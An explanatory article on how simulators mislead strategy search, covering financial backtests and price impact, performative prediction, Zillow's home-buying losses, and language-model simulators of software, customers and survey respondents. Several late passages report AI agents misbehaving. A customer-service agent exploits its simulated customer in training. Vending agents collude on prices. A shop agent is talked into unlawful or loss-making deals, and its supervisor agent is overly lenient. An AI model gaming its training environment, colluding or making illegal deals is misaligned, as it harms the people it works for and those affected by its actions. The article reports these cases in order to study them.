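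Returns were 26% lower in the middle period than in the original one, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 6% a year in the original study would have earned about 4.4% in the middle period and 2.5% after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, because some traders may have learned of the pattern before publication. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. As evidence, they found that returns fell less among shares that are costly or risky to trade, where such investors would be least active.

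Later studies disagree about how much of the literature is overfitted. *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) tested 452 published patterns, giving little weight to very small companies, and found that 65% failed the usual test of statistical significance. *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) followed the original methods closely and reproduced 98% of the 161 patterns for which the original studies had reported clear evidence. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) estimated a replication rate of about 82%, using a method that shrinks each estimate and pools evidence across related patterns. It also found that most patterns held in a new data set covering 93 countries.

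Much of this disagreement comes from how studies treat small companies, whose shares show the strongest patterns and cost the most to trade. The defenders make a good case that most of the published patterns were real features of past prices, but a trader needs to make a profit in the future, after costs. McLean and Pontiff's figures suggest that, on average, somewhat less than half of the published return remains before costs.

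### Orders that move the price

A backtest assumes the strategy could have traded at the recorded prices. Suppose the order book offers 500 shares at 30.01, 400 at 30.02 and 600 at 30.03. A buyer of 1,000 shares uses up the first two offers and part of the third, paying 30.016 on average, while a simple backtest would charge 30.01 for every share. Other traders then see the demand and raise their prices. This response to a trader's own orders is called *price impact*.

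Large investors split an order into many small ones to limit the impact, but the price still moves against them. Noble and colleagues describe the usual finding, in which the price rises steeply at first and then more slowly, roughly with the square root of the amount bought, and partly reverts after the buying stops. A common rule puts the final move at

daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

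Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of 100 million dollars, and a strategy correctly predicts that its price will rise by 0.3%. If the price follows the square-root curve while the strategy buys, the average purchase price exceeds the starting price by two thirds of the total rise during the purchase. The table excludes the cost of selling the shares.

| Order, in dollars | Profit in the backtest | Profit after price impact |
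|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,000 | 1,667 |
| 2.25 million | 6,750 | 2,250 |
| 4 million | 12,000 | 1,333 |
| 6 million | 18,000 | −1,596 |

In the backtest, profit grows in proportion to order size, so a search over order sizes picks the largest one allowed. Once the market's response is included, the most profitable order is 2.25 million dollars, and it earns a third of the profit the backtest shows for that size. The prediction about the share is right in every row, so the loss in the last row comes entirely from leaving out the market's response.

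### Simulated exchanges

To include this response, researchers build simulated exchanges that accept a strategy's orders and change the price accordingly. Noble and colleagues' simulator keeps a running total of recent trades, giving older trades less weight. When buyers have dominated, it makes sales more likely, which pushes the price back down. They tested a strategy that trades on a predictive signal, with and without this mechanism. Profit kept rising with the maximum position the strategy could hold when the mechanism was off, but levelled off or fell beyond a certain size when it was on.

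They also modelled competition for speed. In their data, a trader's computer needs about 29 microseconds to send an order and receive the result. Roughly a quarter of events follow the previous one too quickly to be a reaction to it, often because several firms respond to the same signal at once. In their high-frequency test, a strategy's order therefore fails whenever the simulator's next event comes before the order could arrive. A backtest that fills every order overstates profit most when the signal is strong, since more competitors are then likely to act on it.

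*Agent-based* simulators model the traders themselves. ABIDES (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2020) runs many programs that each follow their own rules and send orders to a simulated exchange. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) used it to train four strategies, one each with zero, one, five and seven competing market makers, and then tested each while the number of competitors kept changing. The best strategy earned an average reward of 3,267, while a benchmark that always switched to the right strategy for the current competition earned 5,254. A method that shifted weight towards whichever strategy had recently done well earned between 4,354 and 4,747, depending on its settings. This method closed much of the gap, but it needs strategies trained in advance for conditions like those it will meet.

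*EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent-based simulator of Chinese share trading that includes rules many other simulators leave out, such as the ban on investors selling shares on the day they buy them. Without this rule, a search could settle on a strategy that Chinese investors are not allowed to use.

EvoMarket uses a component called the Oracle to keep its simulation close to history. Every few seconds of simulated time, the Oracle supplies the real order book for the next checkpoint, and special agents place orders that close the largest gaps between the simulated book and the real one. One simulated hour takes about 12 seconds to run, and the typical price error is below 0.1 yuan. Zhong and colleagues report that ABIDES and another simulator, tuned for an hour by repeated trial runs, had about ten times the error. The comparison is uneven because only EvoMarket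 receives the real order book throughout the run.

The Oracle also makes strategies harder to test. If a strategy buys heavily and the price rises, orders that restore the historical book will push the price back down and remove the impact. Zhong and colleagues address this by adding random noise to the Oracle's targets, with more noise when more outside orders enter the market. In their demonstration of a sudden large purchase, they set the targets around the order book as it stood after the purchase. They therefore built in the lasting effect on the price, so the demonstration cannot show how a real market would respond.

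In learned simulators, a neural network generates the orders. *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) trains the kind of network used for language models on trading records for more than 9,000 US stocks. The network predicts the next order or cancellation from the preceding ones, a conventional matching program processes it, and the resulting price becomes part of the next input. The network can therefore react to a user's orders if it has learned how traders react to such orders.

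### How far the validation goes

Researchers mostly check these simulators against *stylised facts*, statistical regularities that hold in nearly all markets. Large price moves are more frequent than they would be under a normal distribution, calm and turbulent periods tend to persist, and past returns hardly predict whether the price will rise or fall next.

TradeFM reproduces all three. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues also measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real returns, where 0 means the two are identical. For returns over ten seconds, the gap was 0.013 for TradeFM and 0.039 for a standard statistical model. Over two minutes, it was 0.043 for TradeFM and 0.098 for the statistical model. The statistical model did slightly better on the spread between buying and selling prices (0.218 against 0.238), which matters because trading strategies pay or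 earn the spread on every trade. Each simulated run had only 1,024 events, or two to five minutes of trading in a popular share.

Noble and colleagues simulated 1,000 hours of trading in Pfizer shares and compared the mix of events, trading volume, volatility and five-minute returns with two years of real data. They did the same for three other US shares. Volatility matched on average, but extreme returns were too rare in the simulation, so a strategy that fails in sudden crashes would look safer than it is. They chose the strength of the price impact to make the simulated price follow a theoretical curve, so its agreement with that curve is no evidence that the simulator is right. Noble and colleagues advise firms to fit the price-impact mechanism to their own trading records instead.

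| Simulator | What the researchers compared with real data | Live trading of a strategy optimised in it |
|---|---|---|
| Noble and colleagues | Events, volume, volatility and returns of four US shares | None reported |
| ABIDES, as Fernández Vicente used it | He trained and tested his strategies in the simulator | None reported |
| EvoMarket | Replayed orders, and order books corrected towards the real ones | None reported; no strategy was optimised |
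| TradeFM | Stylised facts, distributions of orders and returns, replayed orders | None reported |

None of these works provides the last and strongest kind of evidence. Trading firms may have it but have little reason to publish it. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues say they still have to validate TradeFM for uses such as training trading agents. Fernández Vicente warns that strategies trained in simulators often run into serious difficulties in real markets.

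Matching stylised facts cannot fill this gap, because markets with the same statistics can react differently to a new order. Suppose the price usually rises by one cent after someone buys 1,000 shares. The purchases may push the price up, or the buyers may have information and buy just before a rise that would have happened anyway. Both explanations fit the same records, but a strategy that buys without any information will raise the price only if the first is true. In Hashimoto and colleagues' hedging study, too, the more realistic market generator did not always produce the better strategy.

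A firm can separate the two explanations by making some of its own orders random. Each hour, it might decide at random whether to buy 1% of the daily volume or nothing, and compare the price an hour later. With a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root rule predicts an impact of 0.2%, while the price varies by about 0.8% over an hour for other reasons. About 250 purchases, and a much larger number of hours without one, would measure the impact with a standard error of roughly 0.05 percentage points. The firm could then check whether its simulator predicts the measured impact before using it to search for better order sizes.

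### Forecasts that change what they predict

Price impact begins within seconds of an order. People can also change their behaviour over months or years, once they notice a new rule in use. Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists call it the *Lucas critique*.

At the time, many economists used models fitted to decades of records in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. A government that treated this relationship as fixed might accept permanently higher inflation to reduce unemployment. But the relationship depended on how much inflation workers and firms expected. Once they expected more, they would raise wages and prices in advance, and unemployment would return to its earlier level. Even a model that fits the past perfectly can mispredict the effects of a new policy, because people formed the habits it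 was fitted to under the old policy.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and know, and use that to predict how they would act under a different policy. Such a model can still be wrong about what they want or how well they reason. Simulating customers with language models is a newer attempt at the same prediction.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general mathematical treatment in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. Suppose a share has risen by 4% every Friday afternoon, and a newsletter forecasts the same for next week. Readers buy in the morning, which uses up part of the rise. Let the afternoon gain be

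gain = 4 − k × forecast

where k measures how strongly readers respond. At k = 0.5, a forecast of 4% leads to a gain of only 2%. The newsletter updates its forecast to 2%, fewer people buy, and the gain is 3%. The following forecasts and gains get closer and closer to 2.67%, the one forecast that comes true when people act on it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*.

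Retraining on new data does not always reach the stable forecast. At k = 1.5, the stable forecast is 1.6%, but a first forecast of 4% produces a loss of 2%. Retraining then gives a forecast of −2%, which produces a gain of 7%, and the errors keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast and some technical conditions hold. In this example, k has to be below 1.

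A stable forecast need not be the most profitable one to act on. Suppose k is 0.5 and readers together invest 10 million dollars for each percentage point of forecast gain. At the stable forecast they invest 26.7 million and earn about 0.71 million. If they acted on the false forecast of 4%, they would invest 40 million at a gain of 2% and earn 0.8 million. A team that retrains its model until the predictions come true may therefore stop at a worse strategy than it could have found.

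The post-publication fall in returns that McLean and Pontiff measured fits this description. Scenario methods that redraw their scenarios under each new strategy, such as the one in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, are designed to reach the same kind of stable point.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. The company used statistical models to estimate what a home would sell for some months later, made the owner an offer, carried out light repairs and put the home up for sale. The owner paid a fee in return for a quick and certain sale.

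Such a business can lose money even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose the company makes 300 offers, of which 100 are 6% too low, 100 are correct and 100 are 6% too high. Owners know details about their homes that the model lacks, such as a noisy neighbour or a damp cellar, so they can often tell a generous offer from a poor one. If 10 owners accept the low offers, 30 the correct ones and 60 the high ones, the company buys 100 homes and overpays by 3% on average, or $9,000 on a $300,000 home.

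Economists call this *adverse selection*. Sellers are more likely to accept when the model is too optimistic, just as a search in a simulation favours strategies that the model overrates. A test of the model on all recent home sales would not reveal the problem, because the average error would be zero. Competition makes the problem worse. If three companies with equally good, independent models bid for the same home, and each model's error has a standard deviation of 6%, the highest estimate is on average about 5% too high. The company cannot simply take 3% off every offer, because lower offers change which owners accept.

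According to its filings, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog in repairs and a shortage of workers. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter, saying it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The home-buying segment lost about $881 million before tax in 2021.

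The cause is less certain. Zillow said it could not forecast home prices well enough several months ahead. It told shareholders in a letter that its forecasts had been both too high and too low, and earlier in 2021 it had earned more per home than planned because prices rose faster than expected. Growth then made a change in the market much more costly, because Zillow bought about two and a half times as many homes in the third quarter as in the second and had committed most of the money before resales could show that the new offers were too high.

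A general slowdown in prices does not explain all of Zillow's loss, because Opendoor, its largest competitor, still made a gross profit in the same quarter. Opendoor took large write-downs a year later, when prices fell. Press reports and a shareholder lawsuit claim that Zillow's managers deliberately raised offers above the model's estimates to buy more homes. If so, part of the loss came from that decision rather than the model.

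Adverse selection is a plausible further cause, but nobody has shown how much it contributed. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that companies of this kind concentrated on homes that are easy to value, which limits how much an owner can know about a home's value that the model doesn't capture. This supports the view that adverse selection is a danger in the business, but the study predates Zillow's 2021 losses and cannot explain them.

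Zillow's records of declined offers could help show how much of its losses came from adverse selection and how much from a wrong forecast of the whole market. Many owners who turned Zillow down later sold to someone else. If adverse selection was important, those homes should have sold for more than Zillow estimated, and the homes Zillow bought should have sold for less than it estimated, even among similar homes sold in the same month. If the market forecast was the cause, the estimates should have been too high by about the same percentage in both groups. Zillow's filings do not separate the losses from these two causes.

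## Language models as simulators of people and software

A simulated financial exchange only has to produce orders and prices, whereas a simulated website, database or customer has to reply with text, such as a page, a record, an error message, a question or a complaint. Nobody has equations for these replies, but language models have learned from so much similar text that they can often write plausible ones. Engineers use the models in place of the software in which an AI agent would otherwise plan or train, and firms and governments use them in place of the people whose reaction to a price, message or rule they want to predict.

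### Software imitated one reply at a time

The language model receives a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action. It writes the next state, such as "You open the drawer and see a spoon", and indicates whether the task is complete. The agent reads this and chooses its next action, and the process repeats.

The text is often the only record of the simulated state. If the agent puts a mug in the fridge at step 3 and the model overlooks this at step 20, the simulated fridge will be empty. *EnvSimBench* (2026) calls such errors silent state drift and warns that they corrupt the agent's rewards. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), even strong models given only instructions often get arithmetic wrong and mispredict changes that the agent did not cause.

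Training on recorded runs helps a great deal. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o attempt tasks in a household game (ALFWorld), a virtual laboratory (SciWorld), a text adventure (TextWorld) and an imitation online shop (WebShop). They recorded 40,000 runs in each of the first three and 70,000 in the shop, including failures, and trained small language models to predict the program's next reply. The table gives results for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B. The last three columns are averages over seven agents, and the "real" environment is the original program.

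| Environment | Next state exactly right | Success in the real environment | Success in the model | Success when replayed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

Without this training, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples, predicted 77% of states correctly in ALFWorld and 49% in TextWorld. The TextWorld figures are too low, because a correct prediction that is worded differently counts as an error.

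For the last column, Li and colleagues took the actions that each agent had chosen inside the model and repeated them in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replayed plans by the agents' success rate when choosing actions in the real environment. The result, called the *consistency ratio*, is 0.91 to 0.96 in the first three environments and 0.67 in the shop. In the shop, about 20% of the replayed plans worked, and agents choosing actions in the real environment succeeded 30% of the time, so the ratio is 0.67 even though most of the replayed plans failed.

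The ratio in the shop is low because the agents already did worse inside the model, not because of false successes. Their success rate barely changed on replay. The error in TextWorld is more dangerous. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest agent there, succeeded in every run inside the model but in only 69% of the replays, although it wins 97% of real games. Many runs that the model marked as successes fail in the real game, and an agent trained on the model's results would learn from those false successes.

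The shop model's main difficulty was that it could not predict which products a search would return. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A team can therefore query the real product index and use the language model to simulate only the remaining pages.

Coverage matters here too, but there is little evidence on how to widen it. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 runs by GPT-4o with 1,000 runs from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but this amounts to only about eight more successes in some 200 tasks. The average replayed success of the four agents that supplied no training data hardly changed.

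Similar wording is also a poor measure of whether a prediction is useful. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a predicted shop page that reproduces nearly everything except the product the agent is looking for. The page scores well on similarity, but the missing product changes what the agent does. A page that omits several irrelevant products scores worse, even though the agent's decision stays the same. The paper proposes training the world model so that the agent acts on its predictions as it would in the real environment. This addresses objective mismatch, though a model tuned to one agent's decisions may work badly for another agent.

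### Simulating before a click

Some actions on a website, such as placing an order, cannot be undone, so an agent cannot try several and go back. WebDreamer, the system in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), uses a language model to simulate the results of possible actions before the agent takes one. On three benchmarks, it did substantially better than agents that act without looking ahead. It was also competitive with a search that tries actions on the site itself, and was four to five times as efficient.

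Li and colleagues applied the idea to a single decision, whether to complete a purchase in WebShop. The agent first simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the model predicted success. Otherwise it continued shopping and could check again later. Average success over the seven agents rose from 30.2% to 34.7% with at most two checks, and to 33.7% with up to 50.

Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour, moving it away from the model's training data. Selection may also contribute. If the model has an independent 10% chance of approving a bad purchase at each check, an agent that keeps proposing bad purchases has a 19% chance of a false approval within two checks and a 65% chance within ten.

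### Training on synthetic experience

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a system called DreamGym to train agents in an environment simulated by a language model. The table averages their results over three base models and two training methods, GRPO and the older PPO. WebArena is a set of tasks on realistic websites.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
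|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Synthetic experience only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Synthetic experience, then 5,000 real steps | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

The last row is the most useful result, because a short period of real training after synthetic training matched or beat a much longer period of real training alone. Chen and colleagues count no real steps in the second row, but their result still depends on real data because they trained the simulator on recordings from real environments. They also claim success rates above 30% on WebArena, but the results they report range from 9.1% to 14.5%.

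DreamGym prioritises practice tasks whose rewards have high variance. If a share p of the attempts succeeds, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when half succeed. Chen and colleagues take mixed results as a sign that a task is feasible but hard. However, the simulator also labels each attempt as a success or a failure. If an agent fails a task every time and the simulator randomly labels half of those attempts as successes, that task also gets the highest priority.

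Training agents in simulation does not always help. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained agents in a simulator built from more than 10 million recorded interactions, then tested them on real software. On the Tool Decathlon benchmark, the success rate was 32.4% before training, 31.5% after plain simulation, and 36.1% when the simulator was also given instructions. On MCPMark, the corresponding rates were 21.5%, 24.6% and 33.8%.

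The instructions described hidden facts, such as the contents of a database, and specified when the simulator should return errors or incomplete results. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of better information from the benefit of harder practice.

The team also trained search agents in invented worlds, such as one where 430 people have moved to Mars. An agent cannot answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search, and it does not learn false facts about the real world. This training raised the agents' score on a benchmark of real web searches from 34.0 to 50.3, while training with a live search engine raised it to 45.6. The simulated search engine was designed to withhold full answers, which may explain part of its advantage. A simulator evidently does not have to be realistic in every respect to be useful for training, as long as the skill it teaches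 carries over.

Other systems differ mainly in how much real data they need. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains web agents on a mix of simulated runs and real expert runs. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) works without access to the real environment, using descriptions of the tools and an example run.

### An agent that learned its simulated customer

The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains customer-service agents. The agent works with an ordinary database, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, simulates only the customer. A program gives the main reward by comparing the final records with the correct ones, so the agent cannot earn it by fooling a learned success judge. However, the agent can find phrases that make the simulated customer reveal more than a real one would.

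The researchers trained one agent with a predictable simulated customer (temperature 0.1) and another with a more varied one (temperature 1.0). The first agent earned higher rewards during training. They then tested both agents with a different language model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. In retail tasks, the first agent's score with GPT-4.1 peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its score with the original customer stayed high. The second agent's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first's.

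The same happened in Ha and Schmidhuber's game, where randomness also made tricks less reliable. The test shows that the first agent had adapted to one language model. It included no human customers, so it doesn't show how either agent would serve people. A team can run the same check with little extra work by keeping one simulated customer, built on a different developer's model, out of training.

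Real outcomes provide a stronger correction where they are practical to obtain. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model predicts how well proposed research ideas will work. The system carries out a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their results to the records that the model reads before its next predictions. These tests can reveal overestimates, which are most likely among the top-rated proposals because those were selected for their high predictions, but the system never tests good ideas that the model rates poorly.

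### Imitating people who answer surveys

Simulated customers used for training only have to be varied and roughly believable, but a firm that wants to predict what its own customers will do needs simulations that behave like those customers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as the person interviewed.

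On the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, the simulations matched about 69% of people's answers. When asked again two weeks later, people gave the same answer only 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report an accuracy of 85%. Simulations given only demographic details, without the interviews, reached 71% on the same scale.

This measure corrects for people's inconsistency but not for how easy a question is to guess. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, and people repeat their own answers 85% of the time, then always guessing the majority answer scores 0.80/0.85, or 94%, without using any information about individuals.

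*Digital twins* are simulations of particular people based on detailed data about them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 2,000 Americans some 500 questions each and reported that their twins were about 88% accurate relative to people's own consistency. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins from this panel in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but simulations based on demographics alone were just as accurate. The correlation between twins' and people's answers was only about 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variation between people. The detailed data did raise this correlation, so the twins captured a little about individuals.

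### Predicting the response to a new offer

A firm often doesn't need to predict individuals, because errors about them can cancel in an average. But to decide on a price, it needs to know how the average changes with the price, so an accurate average under present conditions is not enough. Suppose a shop is considering raising a price from 12 to 15 and tries two simulators.

| | Buyers at 12 | Buyers at 15 | Revenue per 100 people at 12 | Revenue per 100 people at 15 |
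|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 30% | 22% | 360 | 330 |
| Simulator A | 33% | 31% | 396 | 465 |
| Simulator B | 45% | 33% | 540 | 495 |

Simulator A predicts sales more accurately at both prices, but a seller who relied on it would raise the price and lose money. Simulator B overstates sales by 50% at each price, yet it would lead the seller to the right decision. Someone who compared the two simulators with a survey of what people buy now would prefer A.

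Language models are prone to confounding when they simulate demand. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) found that changing the price in a prompt can also change what the model infers about everything the prompt leaves out. The model may infer from a higher price that competitors also charge more, so simulated demand falls too little. The same confounding misled the shop whose manager raised prices during festivals. Stating competitors' prices in the prompt can help, but nobody can list every fact the model might infer.

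The evidence is better for predicting the effects of messages. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 US survey experiments with 476 measured effects and more than 105,000 participants. GPT-4 simulated the participants, and its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, whose results it could not have memorised. Park and colleagues also repeated five experiments with their simulated people, who reproduced the same four effects as the real participants did. Five experiments are too few to establish how reliable such predictions are.

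These tests mostly measured what people say in a survey, which may not predict whether they will buy, vote or follow a rule. The Lucas critique also applies, because an interview records habits that people formed under the old prices and rules, and those habits may change under new ones.

### The best of fifty messages

Choosing a message is harder than predicting the effect of one, even with the same simulator. Suppose a health agency has 50 drafts of a letter that encourages vaccination. Their real effects average 3 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. If the agency picks a draft before seeing any predictions, the prediction for that draft is right on average. If it picks the draft with the highest prediction, the predicted effect is about 8 points, but the real effect is only about 4. The draft with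 the largest real effect would achieve about 5.3.

The simulator's correlation with reality is 0.45 in this example. The figure of 0.85 comes from very different experiments, whose effects vary much more than those of 50 letters with one purpose. Hewitt and colleagues also tested predictions for nine large studies that each compared many interventions, which is closer to the agency's problem. Those predictions were less accurate.

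Simulating more recipients of the letter doesn't correct the language model's errors about how people react to guilt, humour or official language, because every simulated recipient shares them. Using an automatic search to rewrite the letter and raise its simulated effect is even riskier.

The agency can use the simulator to choose five drafts and then send each one to a randomly chosen group. If this trial identifies the best of the five, the expected effect is about 4.8 points, compared with 4 from relying on the simulator alone. If about 10% of recipients get vaccinated, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two letters takes about 15,000 people per letter. A small organisation may have to accept less certainty about which draft is best.

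### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a shop combines both uses, since an agent has to operate software and deal with people. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests this in simulation and in reality. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may be dishonest and handles disruptions. A model's score is its average over five runs.

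In a recent version of the vending simulation, three agents ran competing machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents also began to coordinate prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Agreeing prices with competitors is illegal in many countries, so a real owner could not simply adopt the strategy with the highest balance.

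The real counterpart is a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which began as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it at first and lost money, partly because staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second phase with newer models, better tools and fixed procedures largely eliminated weeks with losses, and the business expanded to New York and London.

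| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One simulated year, repeated five times | Months of one continuing business |
| Customers and suppliers | Simulated | Real people and companies |
| Physical work | Simulated | People deliver goods and fill the shelves |
| Conditions | The same for every model | Models, tools and instructions changed along the way |

The simulation and the real shop both test whether an agent can keep stock, prices and orders consistent over a long period. But the real shop's improvement cannot validate the simulation, because too much changed at once, including the behaviour of the customers, who were staff and grew tired of asking for discounts. A proper check would be to run several models under fixed conditions in both settings and compare the rankings.

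The real shop also produced problems that a designer would be unlikely to put in a simulation. The agent was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. It offered a staff member a security job at less than the minimum wage. Staff also voted on a name for a second agent, which was to act as the shop's chief executive. During the vote, someone convinced the first agent without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for one name. The first agent then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a colleague had won the post.

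Anthropic had added the second agent to supervise the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes the supervisor's weaknesses partly to both agents using the same underlying model. A simulated customer or judge built on the same model as the agent could share its blind spots.

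Real operations can supply scenarios for later simulations. Andon Labs had installed seven real machines by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) explains how the histories of real shops and cafes can become repeatable tests. As with replayed market crises, however, a simulator has to supply the customer's reply once a new agent writes something that differs from the recorded history.
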